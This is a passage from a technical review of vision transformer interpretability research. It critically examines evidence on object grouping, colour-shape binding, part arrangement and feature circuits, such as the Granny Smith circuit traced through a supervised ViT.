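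In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe also did better than a probe that classified each patch and then compared the classes, so the model represents more than which patches are "car" patches. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red of a car and the red of the boat. Middle layers separated the individual objects, and late layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. This is only one picture, but the sequence fits the hypothesis fairly well, since the hypothesis concerns kinds of object rather than individual objects.

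Li and colleagues also argue that the network stores grouping in a few directions. They compared the tokens of four identical cars and found that the differences between corresponding patches formed a separate cluster for each car. However, the cars were in different places, so the clusters might reflect position. In their analysis, they count any difference due to position as part of the grouping signal.

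Li and colleagues then shuffled the component that the probe reads among the patches of each image, at layer 18 of DINOv2, and retrained a small network to outline objects from the result. Its score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead replaced each patch's component with the average for its object, the score rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also raised DINOv2's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. The component therefore seems to hold information useful for telling objects apart. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks. They show grouping but don't test whether any feature requires a combination of attributes.

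The grouping is also weaker over long distances. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. He measured how the probe's answer for two patches of the same object changes with the distance d between them:

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the average probability on one set of photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs of patches to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The decaying part of the fitted curve falls to 37% of its starting value over a distance, λ, of about 5.5 patches, although Singal warns that λ depends on the probe and on how he grouped the distances. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest, which contain more pairs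 of distant patches.

Some of this is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Singal emphasises the floor c more, about 0.43 here, which he interprets as a link that does not depend on distance. Interpreting that number requires comparing it with the probability the probe gives to equally distant patches of *different* objects, which may also be fairly high.

His comparison of objects of the same class is more informative. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after he matched the pairs by distance. With a simple measure of token similarity, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points. The network may therefore partly merge a green apple with a red one next to it, which could make it harder to keep each colour with the right apple. The probe linked parts to wholes, such as a mug's handle to the mug,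 as often as it linked two patches of the whole.

### Contours, figures and backgrounds

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for the mechanism behind this grouping. Their images each contained two blobs of the same shape, colour and texture, so a probe could not separate them by appearance. They trained a quadratic probe on these images, then tested it on versions with broken outlines, made either by rotating each patch in place or by rearranging the patches within each blob. Across models, accuracy was generally higher on the intact blobs, so a continuous outline helps the network to group patches. Accuracy on the scrambled blobs was still far above the baseline of about 50%, so other cues also contribute. Part of the drop may also come from testing the probe on a kind of image it never trained on.

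They then searched for attention heads that follow an outline from one patch to the next. They gradually moved one patch on a blob's edge out of line and measured how much attention its neighbours gave it. As a control, they rotated the same patch so that its edge no longer met the edges next to it. Some heads gave the patch much more attention when the edges met, and most of these heads were in the first four layers. The same heads tended to respond this way to blobs, open curves and objects from ImageNet, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets.

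When Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads before the probed layer with their averages, the probe usually lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Ablating random heads often had a less specific effect. Heads like these five could perform the first step of a composition circuit, because they gather information from neighbouring patches according to how the patches' contents fit together. The ablation shows that they contribute to grouping, but not that a later MLP feature uses the outline to identify an object.

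Outlines also help ViTs separate an object from its background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on 25 ViTs to label each patch as object or background, using photographs with one dominant object. It then applied the same probes, without retraining, to versions of the photographs that kept only the outlines and filled the object and background with random textures or colours.

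Probes on early layers did better than chance on ordinary photographs but performed at about chance on the altered ones, so they must have relied on cues that merely tend to accompany objects, such as certain textures. A probe that succeeds on natural images can therefore give the wrong impression of what an early layer represents. Probes on middle layers usually did best, and for several models they were as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

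The probes also worked on random shapes that don't depict anything. They had a strong tendency to label surrounded regions as objects and, to a lesser extent, convex ones, but symmetry had no clear effect. The networks therefore don't need to recognise an object to separate it from its background. A patch in the middle of a shape contains no information about whether the shape is surrounded, so the middle layers must have combined information from many patches. This is good evidence for integration across the image, but the grouping has only two categories, and the study does not test whether later layers use it to recognise objects.

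In this study, MAE was among the most accurate models on ordinary photographs, at about 98%, although it did poorly in Li and colleagues' test. These results are compatible because the tasks involve different kinds of grouping. Separating one main object from a background requires a single label for each patch, while Li and colleagues' probe had to distinguish several objects in a crowded scene.

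### Colour and shape in the same object

These results do not show how the network joins an object's attributes. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied colour and shape in ViTs fine-tuned to judge whether two objects were the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both matched. In a harder task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, as when the objects differed in both pairs.

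In a 12-layer CLIP model, each object's tokens attended mostly to tokens of the same object during the first half of the network. Attention between the two objects peaked around layers 5 and 6, and most attention then moved to the background. Lepori and colleagues describe this as a perceptual stage followed by a relational one. They found similar stages in DINOv2 and in a supervised ViT. They did not find them in a model trained from scratch on the simpler task, or in DINO on the harder task.

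The perceptual stage is weaker evidence that the model joins patches than its name suggests. Each object covered only four patches in this model, and the measure of attention within an object includes each patch's attention to itself. In another version of the model, each object fitted inside a single patch, so the model had no patches to join.

Lepori and colleagues searched for a set of directions that held only colour and another that held only shape. To test the colour directions, they took an image of two objects that differed only in colour and copied the colour component from another image so that the two colours matched. If the model then answered "same", the component held the colour information the model used. Swapping colour or shape separately worked in the early layers but failed from layer 5 onwards.

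By the end of the perceptual stage, an object's tokens contain its colour and shape in separable form. This is almost the opposite of a conjunctive "green and round" feature, which would be hard to edit one attribute at a time. Because the tokens contain both attributes, a later MLP could combine them. The best models exceeded 97% accuracy on a task that requires both colour and shape to match, so they must eventually combine the two comparisons. But the researchers trained the networks to compute this conjunction, so the result doesn't show that a classifier identifies a Granny Smith in the same way.

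Lepori and colleagues also tested whether models could handle new combinations of colour and shape. They trained models on images in which each shape appeared in only two of the 16 colours, or 32 of the 256 possible combinations, then tested them on combinations left out of this training. Across six kinds of model, those that kept colour and shape more separate tended to do better. This is a correlation over very few models, and the pretrained ones may have seen similar combinations in their original training data.

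Models trained from scratch avoid the second problem. Guessing gives 50% on the simpler task. The added training terms encouraged the network either to store colour and shape separately or to attend first within objects and then between them.

| Added training term | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 86.1% |
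| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Both terms improved recombination, and with staged attention, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower on new pairs than on familiar ones. A ViT can therefore handle new combinations of colour and shape, but ordinary training on this small dataset did not make it good at the task. On the harder task, only a model with both terms learned a general solution. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% on familiar pairs to 77.4% on new ones, a larger drop which suggests that it still depended partly on particular combinations. These tests measure whether a network can compare recombined attributes. A test of the hypothesis would also need to check whether a feature for a specific entity responds correctly to them, for instance whether a "Granny Smith" feature stays inactive for a green pear.

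### Parts without their arrangement

A ViT could do all this grouping and still identify objects by their parts, regardless of how the parts fit together. BagNets showed that this strategy can work well on ImageNet. A standard ViT without position vectors would have to use it, because shuffling the patches would not change its output. For the same reason, *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) treats shuffling the patches as equivalent to shuffling the position vectors. A ViT without position vectors could still compute some conjunctions, such as "beak and feathers both present somewhere", but it could not detect whether the beak was on the head.

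Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that ViTs lose less accuracy than a CNN when patches are missing or rearranged. When they blacked out a random half of the patches, a small ViT called DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for a ResNet50 of similar size. A larger ViT reached 37% with only a tenth of the image visible. This gap between ViTs and the CNN probably exaggerates how differently they recognize objects, because the black squares create artificial edges that spread through a CNN's sliding windows, whereas in a ViT the squares line up with the patches.

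Given the 70% figure, strict conjunctions of a few small parts cannot account for most of the network's correct answers. If recognition required three particular parts, each visible in a single patch, all three would survive the removal of half the patches in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of images. Conjunctions of larger parts could survive the removal, since such parts extend over several patches. A network with several alternative ways to reach the same label could also still classify the image correctly. The remaining patches kept their positions, so the test does not rule out a role for arrangement.

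The 2021 study of patch-based augmentation tested more directly whether rearranged images contain enough information for classification, by training a ViT-B/16 only on images whose patches had been altered, for example by shuffling, with the original labels kept. The network learned useful features from images that people could not recognise, but it did worse on ImageNet variants designed to test robustness. A ViT can thus learn to classify without intact objects, although this doesn't show that a normally trained ViT does so.

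Naseer and colleagues also used images whose shape and texture conflict, like the cat with elephant skin, and found that ViTs chose the shape more often than comparable CNNs. After training on images with altered textures, DeiT-S chose the shape about as often as people do. This doesn't show that ViTs represent whole objects, because a network can choose "cat" from a local piece of outline, such as a pointed ear. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* distinguishes local contours from global shape in CNNs. In earlier work, the same researchers scrambled the parts of silhouettes while keeping many of the local edges, and concluded that CNNs use local contours but seem to have no access to global shape.

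Baker and Elder tried to separate the two by cutting silhouettes in half horizontally, flipping the lower half and rejoining the pieces. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as evidence that vision networks depend on local cues. It also notes that flipping half of a symmetric shape may change nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

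Their own test uses pairs of generated pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in the other an elephant. A model scores a point only if it identifies both. With nine categories, random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored arrangement completely would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same label. (The match between the pictures is not quite perfect, since cropping removes slightly different parts of the pieces at the edges. BagNets still scored near chance, so this seems to matter little.)

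Scores varied widely across the 86 models. A supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%, DINOv2-B/14 scored 61.1%, and SigLIP, a ViT trained like CLIP on images and text, scored 77.8%. The supervised model and SigLIP had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 76% and 75%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a network uses arrangement. Shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the new score, and training methods that greatly increased shape bias had little effect on the score.

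The supervised ViT's score is low, but the model must still use some information about how parts are arranged. A model that identified each picture correctly about half the time, independently of the other, would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs. Many studies of ViT features use supervised models of this kind, so the features they label "object" may depend less on arrangement than the label suggests.

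A high score doesn't by itself show that a network combines pieces of an image. The network could treat each piece as separate evidence that depends on its content and position, so that grey skin in the upper left counts towards "elephant" and the same skin in the lower right counts towards "wolf". Adding up this evidence could produce different answers for the two pictures without any feature that combines pieces.

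Doshi and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time, so that each patch could attend only to patches at most one or two steps away, while the class token could still attend to everything. Restricting a middle layer sharply lowered the score. If the class token only collected separate contributions from the patches, this restriction should have had little effect. The result suggests that the middle layers combine information across patches in a way that depends on arrangement, which is closer to conjunction than anything the grouping probes show. The same restriction had a smaller effect in the supervised ViT-B/16.

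Doshi and colleagues go further and conclude that attention beyond two patches is both necessary and sufficient, because blocking only the nearby patches changed almost nothing. But DINOv2 divides these images into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. Limiting attention to nearby patches therefore blocked at least 243 patches, while the opposite restriction blocked at most 13. The damage may reflect how much information each patch lost as well as how far away it was. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 distant patches and check whether the score recovers.

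## Tracing specific features back to simpler ones

A ViT could group patches into objects and combine colour with shape, and still compute "Granny Smith" without using its "green" feature. To test whether specific features depend on simpler ones, researchers have to link concepts in one layer to concepts in a deeper one. Kowal and colleagues made an early attempt to do this for whole networks, using clusters of image regions as the concepts and gradients to link them. The residual replacement model paper, published a year later, uses SAE features instead and also tests the links by ablation.

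### Linking clusters of image regions

Kowal and colleagues call their graph of concepts a Visual Concept Connectome. They build each graph from 50 images of a single class, such as "tow truck".

The method starts at the deepest layer under study and divides each image into regions by clustering the activations at different positions. It then divides each region further using the activations of the next shallower layer, and continues down to the shallowest. Next, it cuts out each region, sets the rest of the image to zero and passes the result through the network again. Clustering the regions from all 50 images gives the concepts for each layer. One cluster might contain wheels and another asphalt.

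To score the link from a shallow concept to a deep one, they first need a direction v in the shallow layer that points towards the shallow concept. They find it by training a linear classifier to separate that concept's regions from random images. Then, for every region x in the deep concept's cluster, they calculate

S(x) = −∇‖f(x) − q‖ · v

Here f(x) is the deep layer's activation for the region, q is the centre of the deep concept's cluster, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the shallow layer's activations. S(x) is positive if a small step along v brings the deep layer's activation closer to q. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the explanation beside it requires one.) The strength of the link is

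e = (number of regions with S(x) > 0) / (total number of regions)

Kowal and colleagues call this method interlayer testing with concept activation vectors. If a step towards "wheel" brings 40 out of 50 "wheel on the road" regions closer to the centre of their cluster, the link has a strength of 0.8. A step in an unrelated direction should bring about half of the regions closer, so the researchers repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keep only the links whose strength differs significantly from 0.5.

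This test can also keep links with strengths well below 0.5, meaning that a step towards the shallow concept usually moves the deep layer away from the deep concept. In a ResNet50, the average link strengths at the first three of the four layers examined were 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, though individual links between concepts may still be strong. At the last layer, where the links lead to the class score, the average was 0.92.

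To check that the concepts matter to the network, Kowal and colleagues chose one at random in each of four layers and subtracted it from the activations:

z′ = z − εq/‖q‖

Here z is the layer's activation, q is now the centre of the chosen concept, and ε sets how much to subtract. Averaged over 50 classes, subtracting q reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions. But random directions are a weak control because each q is an average of real activations. It probably points partly towards the layer's overall average, and removing that could disrupt the network whatever the concept. Subtracting an unrelated class's concept would be a fairer comparison.

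To test the links, they averaged the strengths along all paths from each concept to the class. In both VGG16 and a ViT, concepts with stronger paths tended to produce a higher class score when the network received only their regions. Depth may explain part of this correlation, because regions from deeper layers are larger and show more of the object, and links near the output tend to be stronger. This test, like the suppression test, measures only the effect on the class, so the evidence that one concept depends on another comes from gradients alone.

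The method also builds some of the hierarchy into its results. Every shallow region is a piece of a deeper one, so wheels will appear inside trucks even if the network doesn't compute trucks from wheels. Over the four layers, the average region grew from 10% of the image to 54% in the ViT, and from 3.5% to 47% in VGG16. The nesting makes some growth inevitable, but it doesn't explain why the ViT's early regions were larger, which may be due to the wider reach of attention.

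Kowal and colleagues also compared how CNNs and transformers assemble concepts by measuring the branching factor, which describes how many links a concept has. Over four layers, it fell with depth in the CNNs but stayed about the same in two transformers until the last layer. In that layer, every model had about two concepts, usually the object and its background. The researchers conclude that transformers assemble later concepts from earlier ones in a more complex way than CNNs do.

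The contrast may depend on which four layers they chose. When they analysed every layer, the branching factor began higher and converged to about two in both CNNs and transformers. In both analyses, however, link strengths in the last layer varied more in the transformers. This suggests that a transformer's class score depends more selectively on the final concepts, but it doesn't show how the network formed them.

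### Linking sparse features through the residual stream

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds its graph from SAE features in the residual stream. Each feature in a layer is a node, and an error node stands for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Links connect nodes in neighbouring layers.

In a ViT-B/16, each feature has 197 activations, one per token. Linking every token in one layer to every token in the next would produce a graph too large to read, so the researchers average each feature's activations over the tokens. They argue that interactions between tokens add little information because many tokens encode similar features.

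A link matters to a prediction if the shallow feature changes the deep one and the deep one changes the class score. For a shallow feature u and a deep feature d, the importance of the link is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. The researchers sum this quantity over all pairs of tokens.

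As an invented example, suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3.0 on a photograph and a median activation of 0.5. If each unit of "green" raises a deeper "Granny Smith" feature by 0.4, and each unit of "Granny Smith" raises the class score by 2, the importance of the link between them is 2 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 2. Replacing the "green" activation with its median should lower the class score by about 2 through this link.

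This estimate, called attribution patching, avoids rerunning the network for every feature. Because the researchers need only the total over tokens, they can also combine the tokens before computing the gradients. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image.

Gradients in ViTs are noisy, which makes estimates based on them unreliable. The researchers therefore adapted LibraGrad, a method by Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) that removes or rescales the parts of the gradient that pass through operations such as attention and layer normalisation.

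To find a circuit, the researchers start in the last layer and select the k features with the largest effect on the class score. In the layer before, they select the k features with the strongest total links to those already chosen, and they repeat this down to layer 0. Earlier methods for language models instead ranked a feature by its effect through all later features, including those outside the circuit. For human-readable circuits, the researchers set k to 3.

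### Faithfulness and causality

The paper evaluates its circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score a circuit accounts for:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is an empty circuit. Suppose the class score is 12 for the full model, 2 for the empty circuit and 11 for C. C then accounts for 9 of the 10 points between the empty circuit and the full model, so its faithfulness is 90%.

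The causality score bears more directly on the dependence claim because it measures changes in features rather than in the label. The researchers ablate the circuit's features in one layer and measure the fractional drop in its features in later layers. For example, a deep feature that falls from 4.0 to 1.8 has weakened by 55%. They average these drops over all the layers and later features. Gradients help to choose the circuit, but the causality score comes from the ablations.

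The table also includes Cross-Layer Attribution, which Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) developed for neurons in CNNs in *Automatic discovery of visual circuits*. The residual replacement researchers rebuilt it from its description because its code was not public.

| Measure | Selection method | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
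| Faithfulness | Cross-Layer Attribution | 56.3% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| Faithfulness | Residual replacement model | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Causality | Random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Causality | Cross-Layer Attribution | 57.2% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| Causality | Residual replacement model | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

The researchers evaluated circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and these figures are the area under the resulting curve, which works like an average over the sizes. They therefore do not describe the three-feature circuits. Three features are at most about 0.1% of the dictionary in layer 9 of the supervised ViT, close to the smallest size tested. Including the largest circuits also helps explain why random features do as well as they do, since a circuit with nearly every feature will preserve the class score no matter which features it leaves out.

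A third measure, completeness, is the share of the class score that disappears when the researchers remove the circuit. The loss was 99.6% for the supervised ViT, but removing random circuits also caused a loss of 78.1%, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

Gradient correction greatly improved faithfulness. In the supervised ViT, selecting features by their links to the existing circuit raised faithfulness from 64.9% to 74.2%, and correcting the gradients raised it to 94.1%. The same steps raised causality only from 46.9% to 48.6% and then to 54.5%. Cross-Layer Attribution matched or slightly exceeded this level of causality while accounting for much less of the class score. The paper's explanation is that this method selects features that affect later layers, whether or not they affect the output. A set of features can therefore depend on one another without explaining the prediction.

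The 19-point difference in causality between selected and random features is good evidence that deep features in the supervised ViT depend on shallower ones. But the measure doesn't require the shallower features to be simpler. A "green" feature in layer 4 may be nearly a copy of one in layer 3. Removing the layer 3 feature would then weaken the layer 4 feature and raise the causality score, just as a link from "green" to "Granny Smith" would.

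### From contrast to curves

To explain a feature instead of a class, the researchers replaced the class score m with that feature's activation. They did this for a feature in layer 3 (counting from 0) of the supervised ViT that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 contribute to a line detector in layer 1, and lines contribute to a curve detector in layer 2. Curves and lines together contribute to the feature in layer 3. Lines also combine into curve detectors in the circuits from DINOv2 and CLIP.

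InceptionV1 also builds its curve detectors from line detectors. This intermediate step is less necessary in a ViT, because the filters in its first linear map cover a whole patch and could match a short curve directly. The resemblance therefore suggests that training tends to make both kinds of network build curves from lines.

The evidence is weaker than in InceptionV1, where the weights show how the early detectors line up along the longer curve. In the ViT circuit, averaging over tokens removes the lines' positions, so the circuit can't show whether they lie end to end. The curves in the researchers' earlier test also each fit inside a single patch, so the circuit may combine several attributes of one patch without joining separate patches.

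Position features form circuits too. One feature in layer 3 of the supervised ViT responds to the left side of an object. Features for particular positions in layer 0 combine into a broader position feature in layer 1, which helps activate the layer 3 feature. The error node in layer 2 also contributes, so part of what activates the feature remains unknown.

In CLIP, a layer 4 feature for background at the bottom of the image depends on two layer 3 features, one for the bottom position and one for objects. A colour feature in layer 2 influences the object feature. The layer 4 feature seems to require something like a conjunction, because it should not activate for an object at the bottom or for background at the top. The circuit contains suitable inputs for this, but the researchers did not test how the feature combines them.

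### The Granny Smith circuit

The paper's main example traces one photograph of a Granny Smith apple through the supervised ViT-B/16, showing three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5, these features mostly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and by layer 8 they have become features for round fruit. In layer 9, a feature appears that responds only to Granny Smiths. It persists to the last layer, where it dominates the prediction. The researchers conclude that this feature combines colour and shape.

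The step from layer 8 to layer 9 matters most for the hypothesis, but the circuit only partly explains it. According to an appendix, the error node seems to play a significant role in constructing the next feature. The Granny Smith feature may therefore depend partly on something the SAE did not capture, such as the speckles on the skin, in addition to "green" and "round fruit".

Most of the strong links elsewhere in the circuit connect features that are nearly the same. The researchers compared the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In seven of the ten steps between layers, the strongest links led to the most similar feature in the next layer. The long run of green features in layers 0 to 5 therefore seems to be mostly one kind of information persisting, with little added along the way.

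The step from layer 3 to layer 4 is one of the exceptions, and the researchers interpret it as composition. Two features in layer 3 have similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, while their combined direction has a similarity of 0.62. But geometry alone can produce such an increase when two directions are added. If the two were perpendicular and equally long, the combined similarity would be (0.44 + 0.48)/√2 ≈ 0.65. The layer 4 feature shares something with both, but the similarity doesn't show that the network computed it from them. It is better evidence that the two features have similarly strong links to it.

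In the circuit, gradients link "green" to "Granny Smith" through the layers in between, which makes it plausible that the "Granny Smith" feature depends on the green ones. A direct test would replace the green features with their medians and measure the Granny Smith feature in layer 9, but the paper doesn't report this test. Its causality score averages over many features and images, so it can't confirm this particular link.

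### Freight cars and graffiti

The paper reports ablations for a group of classes for which the network relies on misleading cues. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. In the circuit for one such image, the freight car feature in layer 10 depends on three features in layer 9, for graffiti, containers and wheels.

The researchers removed the graffiti feature and tested whether the network still confused graffiti with freight cars. They used a protocol from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023), which compares images of freight cars with images that contain graffiti but no freight car. The protocol measures AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from the first group gets a higher freight car score than one from the second, where guessing gives 0.5.

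They did the same for six other classes, removing one feature for each, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird", eucalyptus for "koala" and a tennis court or player for "racket". The average AUC over the seven classes (mAUC) rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached an mAUC of 0.917. Removing one feature per class, each found in the circuit of a single image, achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

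This shows that the features affect the class score on many images besides the one used to find them. It doesn't measure whether the freight car feature in layer 10 weakens when the graffiti feature disappears, so the graffiti feature could influence the prediction without affecting the freight car feature.

The example also covers only the last step of a hierarchy. Containers and wheels are already objects, and the ablation doesn't test how the network computes them from simpler features. If the network required graffiti, a container and wheels together, graffiti alone would do little to raise the freight car score. Removing such cues reduced the confusion, which suggests that the network adds up evidence from each cue more than it requires them all at once. The support for this is weak because the mAUC combines seven classes, and images with graffiti may also contain other things that resemble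 parts of a freight car.

### Sums, conjunctions and arrangement

The links in these circuits can't generally distinguish accumulation from conjunction, because each link is computed from a gradient. For example, when both attributes are fully present and their medians are zero, attribution patching would produce the same two equally strong links for the earlier conjunctive neuron, max(0, g + r − 1), as for the plain sum g + r.

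LibraGrad has a property that makes the missing information easy to locate. It divides a network's output exactly into contributions from the inputs and a contribution from the bias terms, which are the fixed offsets the network adds:

output = (contributions of the inputs) + (contribution of the biases)

For the conjunction, this gives 1 = (1 + 1) − 1. For the sum, it gives 2 = (1 + 1) + 0. The inputs contribute the same amount in both cases, so only the bias term makes the first neuron a conjunction rather than a sum. The residual replacement researchers note that this term reflects higher-order interactions between features, but they leave it out of their main analysis and suggest studying it in future.

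The interaction contrast would give a clearer answer. The researchers already have the features and the means to ablate them, so measuring the contrast for the Granny Smith feature should be practical. The error node would complicate the result, because it may carry a second copy of the colour or the shape.

Averaging over tokens also limits the circuits because it can hide how an image's parts are arranged. A photograph of a cat and one with the same parts in the wrong places could produce similar averages for "whiskers", "eye" and "fur", at least in layers where those features respond locally. The strength of a link may still depend on the arrangement, because the gradients come from the original network, which has access to it. But the finished graph shows only that the parts contribute. The researchers acknowledge that some interactions between tokens could be important, especially those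 involving the class token. They also note that their model captures attention and MLPs only indirectly, so a circuit doesn't show which operation joined the parts.

### Links between neighbouring layers

The selection method makes every circuit look layered. It chooses three features from each layer, even if a layer contributes very little, and allows links only between adjacent layers. Because the features in layer 0 are mostly simple, tracing back from any deep feature will nearly always end in simple ones. If the network computed "green" and "Granny Smith" in parallel, the diagram could still place green features at the bottom, and only the strength of the links would show that the two had little to do with each other.

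The researchers also tried selecting a fixed percentage of each layer's features, which gave 95.0% faithfulness in the supervised ViT, and selecting features until their total importance passed a threshold, which gave 93.6%. Both results are almost the same as with a fixed number of features, so the choice of rule matters little for faithfulness, but all three rules build the circuit one layer at a time.

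Suppose an MLP in layer 9 reads "green" from what layer 1 wrote into the residual stream. A graph that links only neighbouring layers would show this direct connection as a chain of green features through all the layers in between. This would produce chains of near-copies like those in the Granny Smith circuit, so such a chain doesn't mean that the layers in between processed the colour.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a method that allows links to skip layers. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP. Their cross-layer version predicts the MLP output of layer j from the sparse features of that layer and all the layers before it:

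ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ

Here zᵢ holds the features of layer i, and Wᵢⱼ is the learned map from those features to the output of layer j. The researchers then calculated how much each layer contributed to the prediction. In CLIP models, most of each MLP's output on the patch tokens came from the features of its own layer, while many earlier layers contributed to the output on the class token.

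The result for patch tokens is consistent with deep layers making heavy use of earlier ones. A transcoder computes the features of layer 8 from the vector that enters that layer's MLP, and this vector includes everything that earlier layers added. A feature in layer 8 can therefore depend on layer 1's detection of green and still count as a contribution from layer 8. The scores also describe whole layers, so they don't show which features depend on which.

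*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders for a related reason, arguing that SAEs "do not cleanly expose causal relations between features". An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, and researchers then have to estimate how the network got from one layer's features to the next. A transcoder imitates an operation inside the network, so its features explicitly describe part of that operation. This makes it easier to trace how features depend on one another, if the imitation is accurate. In Chatzoudis and colleagues' tests on a CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy was lowest around layers 7 to 9, where the best version explained about 86% of the variance.

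### How far the nodes and examples generalise

A circuit is also only as reliable as the features in it. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) caution that SAE features can change from one training run to another, split into several related features, or mix different kinds of content. A second SAE might divide the green feature into "green skin" and "green leaves", which would change the nodes and could weaken individual links. The labels are also uncertain. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that the images or tokens that activate a feature most may not explain it if the feature responds to content that isn't confined to one place. This is especially a problem for deep features, which can be active on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image.

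Järve and colleagues also followed features through training, comparing SAE features from different layers and stages by how similarly they ranked the same images. Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and more often towards shallower layers than deeper ones. Deep layers stabilised sooner than shallow ones, although one might expect the reverse if deep features depend on shallow ones.

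This is not strong evidence against dependence. Järve and colleagues analysed only the class token, which changes little in the first half of a ViT-B/16. The colour and line features that matter for the hypothesis are probably in the patch tokens, where they could have stabilised earlier. Deep features could also stay stable while shallow features change, if the layers in between adjust.

The residual replacement paper provides 12 more circuits, four for each of its three models, and several resemble the Granny Smith example. In the supervised ViT, the circuit for a tabby cat begins with fur texture and whiskers. Whiskers and an eye in layer 8 contribute to a cat's face in layer 9, and stripes and fur in layer 9 help form the tabby feature in layer 10. In CLIP, the edges of a tennis ball lead to a round object, then to a ball, and finally to a tennis ball once the network detects the stripe.

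Two of the DINOv2 circuits, for a hare and a goose, contain the same features for an animal's eye in layers 4 and 5. The network seems to use the same general features for both animals instead of computing separate eye features for each, as the hypothesis would predict for an intermediate concept.

In other circuits, the early features describe parts of the photograph that influence the prediction but aren't always simple components of the object. CLIP's circuits for a wall clock and an oscilloscope begin mostly with background features. In DINOv2's circuit for a weighing scale, one early chain follows the white colour and another follows the printed text, which later splits into a logo and the numbers on the dial.

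Each circuit explains a single image, and other images of the same class may give different circuits. The researchers compared circuits with 100 features per layer for pairs of images. Circuits for images of the same class became more similar in the later layers, while the similarity stayed low for images of different classes. Another photograph of a Granny Smith would therefore probably share many of the same deep features, but its circuit might begin with something other than green.

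## Whether the build-up proceeds in steps from layer to layer

The Granny Smith circuit links only neighbouring layers, so it would appear to build up layer by layer even if the network had combined colour and shape all at once. The stepwise claim needs evidence that the network passes through intermediate levels in order. Under parallel detection, gradual accumulation or repeated refinement, the network would not pass through distinct levels that build on one another.

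### How similar the layers are

Raghu and colleagues made an early comparison of how representations change with depth in ViTs and ResNets. They measured the similarity of every pair of layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, CKA builds a table K of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of images, after subtracting the average. It then compares the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖)

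Here ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. If every pair of images is equally similar in both layers, the score is 1, even if the layers' individual neurons have nothing in common.

The ResNet layers fell into a lower and a higher stage. Similarity was much more uniform across the ViT layers, even between low and high ones. The ResNet also needed many more of its lower layers to reach representations like those in the ViT's lower layers. The last ViT layers were less similar to any part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly change the class token.

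The range of attention may explain part of this difference. A ResNet's receptive field grows gradually across layers, while some ViT heads attend to most of the image from the start. In the two highest ViT layers that Raghu and colleagues plotted, all heads attended globally.

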